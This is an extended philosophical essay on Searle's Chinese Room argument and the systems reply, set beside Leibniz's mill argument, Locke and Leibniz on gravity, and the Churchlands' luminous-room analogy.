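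The philosopher Jack Copeland makes the same logical point about a version in which many people do the operator's work. According to the encyclopedia, he grants that none of them understands Chinese but denies that the whole simulation must therefore lack understanding. This mistaken inference is easier to see with many people, since nobody is tempted to treat any one of them as the whole computer.

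Some defenders of the reply claim more than its negative component but less than Block's positive one. The computer scientist McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compares the operator to Mr Hyde and the process the operator carries out to Dr Jekyll. He agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese but says that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". He doesn't list these conditions, but requiring them allows for systems that give good answers in Chinese and understand nothing.

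### The argument from levels

The negative component of the systems reply shows only that a whole might understand even if its parts do not. Defenders of the reply also argue that we should expect this, because understanding belongs to a higher level of description than the operator's work with shapes.

Block uses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that higher levels can be real. A rigid round peg one inch across will not go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal in a rigid board, because the sides of the hole are only about 0.71 inches long. A description of every molecule in the peg and board would explain why they are rigid. But the geometric explanation is correct as it stands, and it also covers a peg and board made of glass, whose molecules are quite different. Similarly, a program explains what a computer does in a way that also applies to a machine built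 from gears and pulleys. Block concludes that the program level is no less real than the circuit level.

Dennett centred his defence of the systems reply on levels in a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1982, calling the whole room the supersystem and its parts subsystems. Searle had written to him privately that a man with bits of paper is "no different from man alone", however big the program, because paper adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody thinks it does, and that the systems reply claims the supersystem has powers of its own, which need not change what the operator's brain can do.

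Dennett thought we already draw this distinction when we talk about ourselves. He had said that he understands English and his brain does not. Searle found this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach and digestive tract don't. In the 1982 letter, Dennett replied that Searle had chosen a convenient verb, and suggested trying "eat" or "enjoy" instead. A stomach digests pizza, but it doesn't eat pizza, and no part of a person enjoys it. Anyone who looks for the part that does is "on a fool's errand". Dennett thought it was the same error in reverse to deny that the supersystem understands because no subsystem does.

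The disagreement is over whether understanding is more like digesting or more like enjoying. Ordinary usage favours Dennett, since we say that a woman knows English, not that some region of her brain does. This is enough to show that the room could understand even if the operator doesn't. It gives little support to the claim that the room does understand, because the whole in Dennett's example is a person, and nobody doubted that people can enjoy things. No part of a diner enjoys the pizza, but we would not conclude that the diner, the table and the menu enjoy it together. Dennett's wording in the letter is cautious, since he asks whether the supersystem "just might" have powers that its parts lack.

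Dennett described his point as a claim about a "category mistake", the error of ascribing something to the wrong kind of thing, such as saying that a clock's spring keeps time. The philosopher Margaret Boden made a similar charge in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that seeing bean sprouts and understanding English are "properties of people, not of brains". She was discussing another of Searle's variants, in which he sits inside a robot and does the work of its computer. He plays the part of the robot's brain, yet he describes himself as understanding the English rules. Boden thought this was like treating a brain as intelligent, when it only causes intelligence. She also observed that the operator is conscious and a CPU is not. Readers naturally adopt the operator's point of view, so they overlook the system as a whole.

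Boden's principle is also a problem for the positive claim that the system understands. If only people understand English, then the room can understand Chinese only if it is a person, or enough like one. A system made up of a man, a ledger and some scratch paper is not obviously either. Some defenders therefore say that the running program creates a "virtual" mind, distinct from both the operator and the system, and that this mind understands Chinese.

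### Bits of paper

Searle wrote in 1980 that only someone "in the grip of an ideology" would find it plausible that "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" might understand Chinese. Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted his article a year later in the anthology *The Mind's I*, followed by a critical commentary in which Hofstadter argued that the phrase "bits of paper" had led Searle to overlook the size of the program.

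The commentary had misquoted the phrase five times as "a few slips of paper", and Searle, reviewing the book, accused the editors of fabricating a quotation. Dennett apologised for the slip in his letter but said nothing else in the commentary needed changing. Searle replied that the wording mattered because the editors' argument depended on the size of the program, which he had always supposed would fill a very large number of bits of paper.

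Hofstadter objects that Searle substitutes one program for another without saying so. Searle begins with a program like Schank's, which answers limited questions about a few subjects. A person could work through it by hand, though it would take days, weeks or months of tedious work. Searle then asks readers to imagine a program that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and can't tell which is which. To respond as flexibly as a person, this program would have to capture something as complex as a person's whole mind and character. Hofstadter guessed that it would fill "millions, if not billions, of pages". Dennett suggested picturing the operator joined to the Library of Congress and its staff.

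This weakens Searle's appeal to what seems plausible. A man with some scraps of paper seems hardly different from a man alone, and we know what to expect of him. Nobody has encountered a system of a billion interacting pages, so our intuitions about what it could do are much less reliable. But size alone is no reason to think the system understands, since a billion pages of telephone numbers would understand nothing.

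Hofstadter also overstates when he says that nearly all of the understanding must lie in the symbols on the paper. Those symbols do nothing until somebody uses them, and Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, concedes that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add two and two. The reply is more plausible if understanding belongs to the whole process of reading, looking up and rewriting symbols, in which the operator is necessary but contributes no knowledge of Chinese.

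Hofstadter's best argument uses a case that the philosopher John Haugeland put to Searle. In it, a woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another. Whenever a neuron would have sent a signal, a tiny, extremely fast demon in her brain stimulates the next one exactly as the signal would have, so her brain works as a healthy brain would. When Haugeland asked whether she still thinks, Searle said that her neurons "still have the right causal powers" and just need some help from the demon.

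Searle therefore ascribes thought to the woman without considering what the demon understands. Hofstadter enlarges her brain to the size of the Earth, much as Leibniz enlarged his machine, and slows the demon to a human pace. The demon is now in a position similar to that of Searle's operator, but Hofstadter sees no reason to start listening to him instead of her.

The case is good evidence for the negative component, since by Searle's own account someone can do work that all of a system's thinking depends on without sharing its thoughts. The case does not support the positive component, because Searle explains his verdict by appealing to the powers of the woman's neurons. The Chinese Room contains no neurons except the operator's own, and whether paper could do the same job is the point in dispute.

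### The theory behind the positive claim

The usual support for the positive claim is functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a mental state to a doorstop, which is a doorstop because of what it does, whatever its material. On this view, to understand a question about a restaurant would be to have a state that the question causes, that draws on stored information about restaurants, and that helps to produce a suitable answer. A pattern of marks on paper could be such a state, provided that incoming questions change the marks and the marks affect what comes out in the right way. The argument for the positive component can then run:

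1. To understand Chinese is to have states that play certain causal roles.
2. Running the right program is enough to make a system's states play those roles.
3. The operator, ledger, data and notes together run the right program.
4. So together they understand Chinese.

This explains how the operator can fail to understand. His own thoughts play other roles, such as leading him from one page to the next, while the states that play the roles required for understanding Chinese belong to the whole room. *Responding to Searle* makes the related point that a list of parts omits the functional relations that make them a system. Searle lists what is in the room and finds nothing likely to understand, but a human being described as a quantity of carbon and oxygen molecules would seem equally unlikely to understand anything.

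The first premise requires functionalism only about understanding, so someone can accept the premise and still deny that causal roles are enough for pain or conscious experience. Block takes roughly this position. He believes the Chinese system may well think, but he doubts that there is anything "it is like" to be that system.

The second premise, that a program can capture all the roles that matter, is stronger than functionalism. A functionalist could reject it by holding, for example, that a state cannot be about hamburgers unless it is causally connected to hamburgers outside the room.

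Dennett accepts a general form of the argument but adds a condition about speed. Searle holds that we cannot give an object a mind merely by programming it. Dennett describes programming as reorganising the way each of the object's states leads to the next, and he thinks this could give something a mind. But he argues that a creature too slow to deal with a changing environment would not be intelligent in practice, however complex its workings. A program therefore counts as the right one only if it can run fast enough for the inputs it receives. Hofstadter thought Searle's room would probably take a century or more to produce one answer. A functionalist could therefore expect a fast machine to understand Chinese while doubting that Searle's much slower room would.

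Block says that we will accept the positive claim to the extent that we find it plausible, as an empirical theory, that thinking consists in manipulating symbols. He also warns that describing a system in some vocabulary does not show that it has a genuine level of that kind. There must be distinct laws and explanations at that level, and we can find out only through research whether there are any. Similarly, McCarthy says that a program that understands would be no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is. Even a perfect conversation in Chinese would therefore not supply the theory that the positive claim requires.

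### Whether the reply assumes its conclusion

Searle complained that the systems reply "simply begs the question" because its defenders insist, without argument, that the system understands Chinese. The only grounds he could find for their claim were that the room takes in and gives out the right symbols and has a program linking the two. But he had designed the example to show that these are not enough for understanding, so his opponents could not assume that they are.

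This is a fair objection to some versions of the systems reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who held that a system that appears to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". Searle denies this, and Kurzweil's statement gives him no reason to accept it.

Block's version is less vulnerable because he agrees with Searle that giving good answers is not enough for understanding. He imagines a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up a stored reply to everything a judge might type, and he says it has the intelligence of a jukebox. He supposes that the program in the room reproduces the processing in a real Chinese speaker's head. But he still relies on the theory of mind that Searle's example is meant to refute, so he needs evidence for that theory that the room doesn't provide.

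The philosopher Michael Shaffer argued in 2009 that the familiar versions of the reply do beg the question, but that a version about possibility succeeds. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that in some possible worlds understanding emerges from sufficiently complex manipulation of symbols. If so, Searle cannot claim that a program could never be enough for understanding. But Searle would presumably deny that such worlds exist, so it is hard to see how this version avoids begging the question.

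The negative component doesn't face this difficulty. Searle set out to prove that no program is sufficient for understanding, and a critic who finds a gap in a proof doesn't have to prove the opposite. *Responding to Searle* leaves open whether the reply is correct, but says that Searle must show independently that the whole lacks the higher-level properties that its parts lack. Until he does, his dismissal of the system begs the question as well.

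In his 1982 answer to Dennett, Searle denied that he had ever argued from the subsystems to the supersystem. He was partly right, since in 1980 he had identified himself with the computer, which is a different step, though it works only if we can disregard everything else in the room. He now called the distinction between levels "quite valid" but irrelevant, arguing that neither the man nor the supersystem has any way to attach meaning to the Chinese symbols. Even a supersystem as big as the Library of Congress, he said, would have only more symbols and more rules. If Searle can establish this, the systems reply is wrong to attribute understanding to any whole system that has only a program to rely on, and he no longer needs to infer anything from the operator's ignorance.

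## Searle: a brain understands, but not by running a program

No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain knows Chinese, just as neither the operator nor his scratch paper does in the room. Searle therefore has to explain why the brain can attach meanings to Chinese symbols if the whole room cannot. He answers that neurons have physical powers that produce understanding. A program can run on almost anything, so running one does not guarantee that those powers are present.

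### Only a machine could think

Near the end of his 1980 article, Searle answers four questions that he thinks people confuse. He says a machine could think, since we are thinking machines. An artefact could also think, if someone built it with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, because duplicating the causes can duplicate the effects. A digital computer could think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because people fit that description too. He answers no only to the last question, whether something could think solely because it runs the right program.

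Leibniz looks for the thinker in something without parts, while Searle writes that "only a machine could think", by which he means a brain or something with the same powers. He accuses his opponents of dualism, arguing that if the mind is a program, it has no essential connection with the brain, and a Cartesian soul could run it as well as an electronic machine could. He concedes that this is not the traditional dualism of two substances.

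The accusation is a little unfair. People can play chess with pieces of wood or ivory, but that doesn't imply dualism about chess. Most defenders of strong AI think a mind needs some physical system to run it, but not a particular one.

### The argument from syntax and semantics

Searle restated his case in a 1984 book, *Minds, Brains and Science*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument as follows:

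1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself does not constitute semantic content and is not sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves do not constitute minds and are not sufficient for them.

Programs are formal in the same sense as the operator's rules. Searle says that if someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer will type "4" without knowing that "4" means 4. The belief that it is raining, by contrast, is defined by its content, including the conditions under which it would be true. Speakers of different languages can share this belief, though the sentences they use to express it look nothing alike.

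The argument doesn't mention the operator. If it is sound, it applies equally to a man, a room and the Library of Congress, so it would give Searle what he needed in his 1982 answer to Dennett. The difficulty is the premise that syntax is not sufficient for content, which, according to the encyclopedia, is supported by the Chinese Room itself. But the room shows only that a man can handle symbols correctly without learning what they mean. If the systems reply is right that his ignorance doesn't show whether the whole system understands, the room can't establish the premise, and Searle can't use the premise to defeat the systems reply.

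He does have some support that doesn't depend on the operator. Logicians who design an artificial language first lay down its symbols and rules, then assign meanings to them. Searle wrote in 1989 that formal symbols have no meaning "except insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them". For example, a program that adds columns of figures works the same way whether the figures record rainfall or debts, and nothing in its rules determines which. Many critics reply that a computer's states could get their meaning from causal links to one another or to things outside, with nobody there to interpret them.

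Other critics object to applying the premise that programs are purely formal to a running computer. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument in 1996. In his version, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. People do make cakes by following recipes, so the reasoning must contain a mistake.

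Searle had an answer to this in 1980. He said that a program's formal properties have no causal powers except to produce the next stage when the machine is running. A particular machine has many other powers, but the same program could run on a different machine that lacks them. The parody is also not quite parallel, because a recipe specifies the flour and butter that make the cake crumbly, while a program doesn't specify what the machine is made of.

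Chalmers is still right that a machine runs a program only if its states cause one another in the pattern the program lays down. Every machine that runs the program shares this causal pattern, which is more than a set of marks on a page. The premise that syntax is not sufficient for content seems clearly true of the marks, but strong AI is a claim about the causal pattern, and it is much less obvious that this could not be sufficient.

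### The causal powers of the brain

In his abstract, Searle assumes as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. Because no program is sufficient, he infers that the brain cannot produce intentionality just by running one. He also infers that any other mechanism that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's, an inference he calls trivial. The mechanism has to equal the brain only in its power to produce intentionality, not in every detail. Similarly, an electric heater has powers equal to those of a coal fire if it can warm the same room, even though it makes no smoke.

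Searle thinks intentionality is as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on the biochemistry that gives rise to it. Nobody expects a computer simulation of these processes to produce milk or sugar, or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, so he asks why anyone would suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything. He thinks only experiment can settle whether other materials could produce thought, just as it would settle whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

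The comparison is persuasive only if understanding resembles milk in the relevant way. Milk is a substance, so a process that produces no substance can't produce milk. By contrast, a computer connected to an oil refinery really controls the refinery rather than simulating control, as Dennett pointed out in his 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books. Understanding a story doesn't seem much like a substance. It may not be much like control either, but Searle gives no independent reason for grouping it with milk.

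Some critics accept that the brain's causal powers matter but disagree with Searle about what they are. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, locates them in the "patterns of interconnectivity that carry out the right information processing". Boden similarly held that the brain's biochemistry matters to psychology only because it supports functions that carry information. If they are right, the brain does produce understanding, as Searle says, but through an organisation that something other than a brain might share.

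Searle did not claim to know how the brain produces understanding. In *Brain Research Reviews*, Searle (1998) wrote that an explanation of exactly how brain processes cause consciousness would be the "most important scientific discovery of the present era". This makes one of his earlier claims look too confident. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and Searle declared in 1980 that such materials are "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality. He may well be right, but if nobody knows which features of neurons produce understanding, it is hard to be sure which materials lack them. His case against strong AI requires only the weaker claim that a system could run the program and still lack the powers that produce understanding.

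### A walk among water molecules

In his 1983 book *Intentionality*, Searle replies to Leibniz with what he calls an "exactly parallel argument" about water (quoted in Feser 2011, *Leibniz's Mill*). If we entered a system of H2O molecules as Leibniz's visitor enters the mill, we would find only pieces pushing one another, and nothing to explain why water is liquid. Yet the behaviour of the molecules does explain it. Searle says that in both cases we would be "looking at the system at the wrong level". We would not find thirst or a visual perception in an individual neuron or synapse, just as we would not find liquidity in an individual molecule.

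Crane retells this as a walk around the parts of a single molecule, but Searle's visitor is among many molecules. This matters because one molecule is not liquid, and a visitor would never learn why water flows by studying its parts. A visitor to a large system of molecules is surrounded by everything that makes the water liquid, and might understand why it is liquid by looking at more of the system.

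Landesman, the modern defender of the mill argument, bases his objection on this. According to Feser, he says the visitor could observe the whole system instead of one molecule at a time. If liquidity is a certain kind of interaction between molecules, the visitor would then observe it. If it is instead the way water looks or feels to us, it belongs to our experience and not to the water, so it doesn't matter that the visitor misses it. Thoughts and perceptions do belong to the mind, but a visitor who watched all the neurons of an enlarged brain together would still observe neither.

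Feser adds that Searle's other views support Landesman. Searle holds that liquidity is equally open to every observer, whereas a conscious experience is directly accessible only to the person who has it. He nevertheless kept comparing consciousness to liquidity. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, quoted in Robinson's *Searle and Subjectivity* (2023), he calls consciousness a higher-level property of the brain in the same "utterly harmless sense" in which liquidity is a higher-level property of water molecules. Paul Churchland, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, took its central issue to be the claim that mental phenomena are irreducible to objective features of the brain. Liquidity, by contrast, is reducible. Colin McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, therefore questions whether the brain is related to the mind as the molecules are to the liquid.

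The objection is strongest for consciousness. Searle's examples in the passage, thirst and visual perception, are conscious states, so he can't reply that he was discussing only the understanding of language. But he can still use the comparison for a limited purpose, to show that a whole can have a feature that none of its parts has, and that someone can walk among the parts without noticing what explains it. The comparison doesn't show that neurons could explain thirst as fully as molecules explain liquidity.

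This limited result answers Leibniz only on some readings. If *Monadology* 17 argues from our inability to conceive of a mechanical explanation, as Searle and Duncan think, the water case is a useful warning against trusting what a visitor fails to see. Leibniz could still reply that mechanical explanation works for water. Someone who knew how the particles slide past one another could work out that the water would flow, but Leibniz denies that anyone could work out a perception this way.

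If Lodge and Bobro are right that Leibniz's argument depends on the unity of perception, Searle's comparison with water doesn't answer it. For Leibniz, a glass of water is an aggregate, and it can be liquid without representing many things in a single undivided subject. He could accept Searle's account of liquidity and still deny that an aggregate perceives.

### Levels in the brain and in the room

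A defender of the systems reply can use Searle's answer to Leibniz against Searle himself. A visitor to the Chinese room finds a man, books and paper, but nothing that understands Chinese. Like the visitor to Leibniz's mill, this visitor may be looking at the wrong level. In the 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle quoted with approval Dennett's remark that "levels do make a difference", but he refused to apply it to the room as Dennett did.

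His reason is that neurons cause the brain's higher-level features, whereas a program only specifies which state follows which. He compares neurons to water molecules, whose behaviour causes liquidity, a feature of the water they make up. In the same way, he says, neuronal processes cause thirst, which is a feature of the brain. The philosopher Ingvar Johansson collects statements of this view from Searle's writings between 1983 and 1997. Someone who knows what the molecules are doing can tell that the water is liquid, but someone who knows only that a system is running a certain program knows little about its other physical powers.

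Searle can consistently treat the two cases differently. Leibniz claims that no arrangement of parts could perceive, and to resist him Searle needs only the possibility that a whole has a property its parts lack. He doesn't need the example of water to prove that brains think, because everyone in the dispute already agrees that people do. But they disagree about whether there is any understanding in the room, and an appeal to levels doesn't show that there is. Block's division of the systems reply into a negative and a positive component implies the same.

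But the appeal to levels doesn't entitle Searle to say that the room understands nothing. The room is also a physical system, and whatever it does as a whole results from the causal powers of its parts, such as the operator's hand, the ink and the shelves. The important contrast is therefore between the claim that neurons, working as they do, produce understanding and the claim that any physical system would produce it by running the right program. Searle can reasonably demand an argument for the second claim, but to show that it is false, he still needs the premise that syntax is not sufficient for content.

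Liquidity also supports Searle's argument less well than photosynthesis does. Mercury and alcohol are liquids, though they have little chemistry in common with water. They are liquid mostly because of how their particles move in relation to one another, and in the sentence that Robinson quotes, Searle describes the molecules of liquid water as "rolling around on each other". A functionalist could say that understanding likewise depends on how parts interact and not on what they are made of.

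Searle could reply that a computer might track every molecule in a glass of water, and match the water's states at each step, without anything in it being wet. Liquidity requires particles that actually move and attract one another. Many materials can therefore be liquid, but a matching sequence of states is not enough. If understanding is similar, Martians might have it and a programmed computer might not, as Searle believes. The example shows that his position is coherent, but it provides no evidence that understanding is like liquidity in this respect.

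In the 1990s he looked for a deeper difference between the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that "you can assign a computational interpretation to anything", even the molecules in the paint on a wall. On this view, a program exists only relative to someone who interprets the machine, so it isn't a real level of the machine in the way that liquidity is a real level of water. Block, Chalmers and others answer that a computer, unlike a wall, would also have gone through the right states if its input had been different. This seems to be a real difference, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

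### Powers that nobody could detect

In a 1982 letter in The New York Review of Books, Dennett objects to the whole idea of special causal powers. He agrees that a program has no causal powers of its own, but argues that a program running on hardware connected to the world can have many, such as the power to make out payroll cheques, guide missiles or run a refinery. Dennett calls these *control powers*. He reports that Searle had admitted in conversation that a silicon chip, or even a contraption of beer cans if it somehow ran fast enough, could in principle have all the control powers of a human brain, and so could control everything a human body does.

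Such a body would weep at funerals and describe its feelings, and other people could not tell it from a normal human being. On Searle's view it might still have no mind, because the hardware might lack some further power that brains have. The control powers already account for all of the body's behaviour, so Dennett asks where else the physical effects of this further power would show up. According to Dennett, Searle answered that they would show up in the person's consciousness of his own intentionality. Dennett replies that if the effects are physical, outsiders must be able to detect them in principle, and if only the person can detect them, they seem not to be physical. Searle would then be a dualist, which he firmly denies.

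Dennett thinks there is no further power. Anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food, and anything with all the causal powers of oxygen is oxygen. Likewise, a device that duplicated all the brain's control powers would be a working artificial brain, and its owner would have a mind in the only sense Dennett finds intelligible.

Searle replied that mental states are features of the brain, as solidity is a feature of a table, and not an "extra juice" that neurons secrete. He accepted the consequence that Dennett found absurd, that two systems could produce the same behaviour although only one had mental states. He compared this to steam and electric locomotives, which can haul a train equally fast and far though they work on quite different internal principles. He said that Dennett missed this because his behaviourism led him to look only at external effects.

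The locomotives answer part of the objection. A difference that doesn't affect the train's speed need not be mysterious or non-physical, since anyone can open the engine and see whether it has a boiler or a motor. Searle can say that the difference between a brain and the beer cans is also physical, and that neuroscientists could find it by looking inside.

They would still have to know which of the many differences they found mattered. With locomotives, nobody disputes which difference matters, because we know what steam is and can check for it. Inspection would show that beer cans contain no neurons, but not that only neurons can produce a mind. The subject's own report wouldn't help either, because the beer-can system would give the same report.

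The locomotive example doesn't settle whether Searle or Dennett is right, because they make different assumptions about what a mind corresponds to in it. Searle assumes that having a mind is like raising steam, so a system can behave just as well without one. Dennett assumes that it is like pulling a train, which both locomotives do, and it would be odd to say that the electric one only simulates pulling.

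Not all of Searle's opponents share Dennett's view of behaviour. Block, who imagined the jukebox-like machine, can accept the point about locomotives and add that the internal difference that matters is in processing, and that beer cans could in principle do the same processing as a brain.

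## Does failing to find thought among the parts show that it is not there?

A neuroscientist who opened Searle's beer-can machine would be in much the same position as Leibniz's visitor to the mill. Both could see every part and watch how it moves, but neither would see a thought. Whether they could conclude anything about the machine from this depends on what exactly they failed to find.

### Not seen, not explained, not explicable

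It is easy to run three claims together here:

1. The visitor does not see any thought in the mill.
2. Nobody can at present explain a thought from what the visitor sees.
3. No explanation of a thought from such parts is possible.

Richard Rorty and Paul Churchland, like Landesman, took Leibniz to rely on the claim that mental states are not visible in the mill. Lodge notes that neither supports this reading with evidence from the text, and this reading would make the argument very weak. Someone who opens a pocket watch sees wheels and a spring but no timekeeping, yet those parts explain how the watch keeps time.

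A failure to explain something may only reflect the limits of current knowledge. An anatomist who dissected a hen in 1714 would have found nothing to explain why chicks resemble their parents. The explanation was in almost every cell of the bird, but biologists took more than two centuries to recognise it. Leibniz concludes that perception does not belong to the machine at all, so he needs to show that no explanation in terms of its parts is possible.

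Crane finds the argument "as question-begging as it could get". The mechanists' hypothesis is that parts pushing one another explain perception, so Leibniz seems to assume that they are wrong when he says that the visitor finds only such parts. Crane's objection would be fair if Leibniz meant the walk through the mill as a complete proof. But a mechanist who says that the pushing explains perception has not yet said how, and the visitor is entitled to ask. A watchmaker could explain in a few minutes how the parts of a watch make it keep time. The walk through the mill is therefore a good challenge to the mechanists. To make it a proof, Leibniz needs a reason to think that nobody will ever meet the challenge, and a principle that lets him infer from this that the mill has no perception.

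### The principle that nature is intelligible

Leibniz relies here on a principle he also used against Locke in the preface to the *New Essays on Human Understanding* (in Jonathan Bennett's 2005 version), that a thing's natural qualities must arise intelligibly from its nature. A ball's roundness meets this condition because a ball is extended, and being round is a way of being extended. Perception in a machine does not meet it if no creature could conceive how perception arises from size, shape and motion.

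Leibniz grants Locke that we must not measure God's power by what creatures *do* conceive, but he thinks we can measure nature's powers by what creatures *could* conceive. He means what an intellect far better than ours could conceive if God gave it every opportunity to understand. His practical reason for the principle is that without it, he says, philosophers could explain anything by inventing a faculty for the purpose, as though a watch told the time by a "horological faculty" and had no need of wheels.

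This generous standard makes the principle easier to believe, since a perfect intellect could quite plausibly understand everything in nature. But it makes the principle harder to use, because the visitor to the mill is an ordinary person, whose bafflement is poor evidence of what a perfect intellect could conceive. The principle also depends on Leibniz's view that God would not create a world with arbitrary connections. A reader who doesn't share that view may suspect that there is nothing further to understand about some connections in nature.

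Leibniz faced such an argument himself, from Bayle. Leibniz held that the soul and the body never act on each other, and agree only because God made them to keep time together, like two clocks. Bayle could see why a dog passes from pleasure to pain when a man hits it while it is eating, but not how its soul would do so by itself, at that very moment, if the blow never fell. In his private notes on Bayle's objections, which appear in *Leibniz's exchange of views with Bayle* (2010), Leibniz did not accept that Bayle's difficulty counted against his theory. But in the same notes he dismissed the common view, that soul and body influence each other, as "inexplicable".

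Leibniz gave the warning Lodge quotes, against treating a failure of imagination as a conflict with reason, in his public reply to these objections in 1702. To imagine something is to form a picture of it. Nobody can picture a figure with a thousand sides clearly enough to tell it from one with a thousand and one, but anyone who knows some geometry understands the difference.

Leibniz asks us to picture the inside of a mill, so the warning applies directly to his argument, unless he is also relying on something more definite, such as the unity or activity of perception.

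### The argument against gravity

The preface to the *New Essays* contains a second argument of the same form, and that argument failed. Locke had written in his *Essay* that bodies act on one another only by pushing, because he could conceive of no other way. Newton's book changed his mind. As Leibniz quotes him, Locke told the Bishop of Worcester that matter attracts matter in a way he still could not conceive, and that it was therefore too bold to limit God's power by our narrow conceptions. Locke promised to correct the passage. He then used gravity as a precedent, arguing that if God has given matter one power that we cannot derive from our idea of body, he might also give it the power to think.

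Leibniz rejected the precedent along with the conclusion. Duncan sets out his argument about gravity in steps, which come to this:

1. Nobody could conceive a mechanical explanation of how matter has Newton's power of attraction.
2. If nobody could conceive a mechanical explanation of how matter has some power, then matter does not have it, miracles aside.
3. So, miracles aside, matter does not have the power of attraction.
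4. Matter therefore has this power by a miracle or not at all.
5. We should not explain the workings of the physical world by miracles.
6. So matter does not have the power of attraction.

Leibniz accepted that apples fall, but he thought that other bodies must push them down and that no body can pull on another across a distance.

The first premise has held up well, since nobody has produced a successful theory of gravity in which bodies only push one another. Few people today would dispute the advice about miracles either. The second premise is mistaken because it requires that a natural power be conceivable *mechanically*, while Leibniz's general principle requires only that it be conceivable. He treats the two requirements as the same when he says that it is not possible to conceive how matter could attract, "that is, to explain it mechanically".

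According to Newton's law of gravitation, two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Anyone who understands the law can use it to work out a planet's path around the sun. A defender of Leibniz might object that the law gives the strength of the attraction but doesn't explain why bodies attract each other. If so, attraction is a brute fact, and Leibniz's argument fails because the principle that everything natural is intelligible is false. If the law does make attraction intelligible, the principle survives, but the argument still fails because something can be intelligible without being mechanical.

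Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity gives Leibniz a little support, because it replaced Newton's immediate pull at a distance, which Leibniz had found absurd, with the curvature of space and time around matter. But this explanation isn't mechanical in Leibniz's sense either, and it used mathematics that did not exist in his lifetime.

Locke, like Leibniz, couldn't conceive how gravity worked, and he kept saying so even after he accepted it. Both men had learned what a body can do from the same mechanical theory, so they found the same things inconceivable. Their agreement was therefore evidence about the theory, but it was little evidence about matter. This is a serious problem for the mill argument, because Leibniz applies the same standard of explanation when he makes that argument one paragraph later, and he expects Locke to share his intuition for the same reason.

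As Duncan points out, the case of gravity does not refute the argument about the mind. Gravity became intelligible once people stopped insisting that it be explained by pushes, but it is far from clear that perception would become intelligible in the same way. If the parts of the mill attracted and repelled one another as well as pushing, the visitor would have more to observe but would seem no closer to explaining a perception. A new law of motion was also the right kind of explanation for attraction because attraction is a power to change how bodies move, whereas perception, at least on the face of it, is not a way of moving.

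Leibniz can therefore repair the argument by claiming that no *physical* explanation of perception is conceivable, whatever forces physics may discover. But this is a claim about every possible physics, and a visitor who has seen only the mill's wheels has little basis for it.

Lodge thinks both arguments may depend on Leibniz's view that mechanical matter is wholly passive. That view would give him a reason to deny matter both attraction, which is an active power, and perception. On this reading, Leibniz does meet the standard he set for Bayle, since he names a definite conflict. But gravity then becomes a more serious problem for his argument about the mind, because if matter attracts, it is not wholly passive, and the argument loses a premise.

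### The luminous room

Paul Churchland and Patricia Churchland built a case to show how an argument like Searle's can go wrong. In an article published alongside one by Searle, Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, go back to 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagine a critic who answers him as follows:

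1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces alone do not constitute luminance and are not enough for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism do not constitute light and are not enough for it.

The critic supports the third premise with an experiment. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light. But the room stays pitch-black, and the critic declares it inconceivable that just moving forces around could make light.

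Maxwell could answer that the man is pumping the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. A magnet that moves up and down once a second produces waves about 300,000 kilometres long, whereas the waves of green light are about half a thousandth of a millimetre long. The critic would reply that frequency is irrelevant, since on Maxwell's theory the room already contains everything essential to light. Maxwell could then insist, correctly, that the room does contain a kind of light, too feeble and too long in wavelength for human eyes, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at him.

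The argument has the same form as Searle's argument from syntax and semantics, with forces in place of syntax and luminance in place of semantics. Churchland and Churchland conclude that the Chinese Room does not justify Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, though they allow that the premise may be true. They agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, and they doubt that machines of that design will ever think, because such machines had done badly at tasks that brains do quickly. But they object that Searle treats the limits of what he can imagine as evidence about what is possible. They compare him to Bishop Berkeley, who found it unintelligible that waves in the air could be sound, and to Blake and Goethe, who could not conceive that small particles could be light.

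Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, replied that the two cases are not analogous. Electromagnetic radiation has physical effects, and physicists explain light by those effects "right down to the ground". Formal symbols have no comparable powers, as he had argued in 1980. Further research could reveal unsuspected powers of magnetism, but there is nothing left to discover about a program's noughts and ones.

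Searle poses a dilemma for the Churchlands' comparison of a program to a magnet. If they mean syntax in the abstract, it has no causal powers and so cannot resemble a magnet. If they mean the hardware that runs the program, the comparison works but does not help strong AI, which holds that the hardware is irrelevant. He answers the charge of begging the question by saying it is a logical truth that uninterpreted symbols are not thoughts. The man in the room could decide to read the Chinese symbols as chess moves, and someone at the window could read them as stock market predictions.

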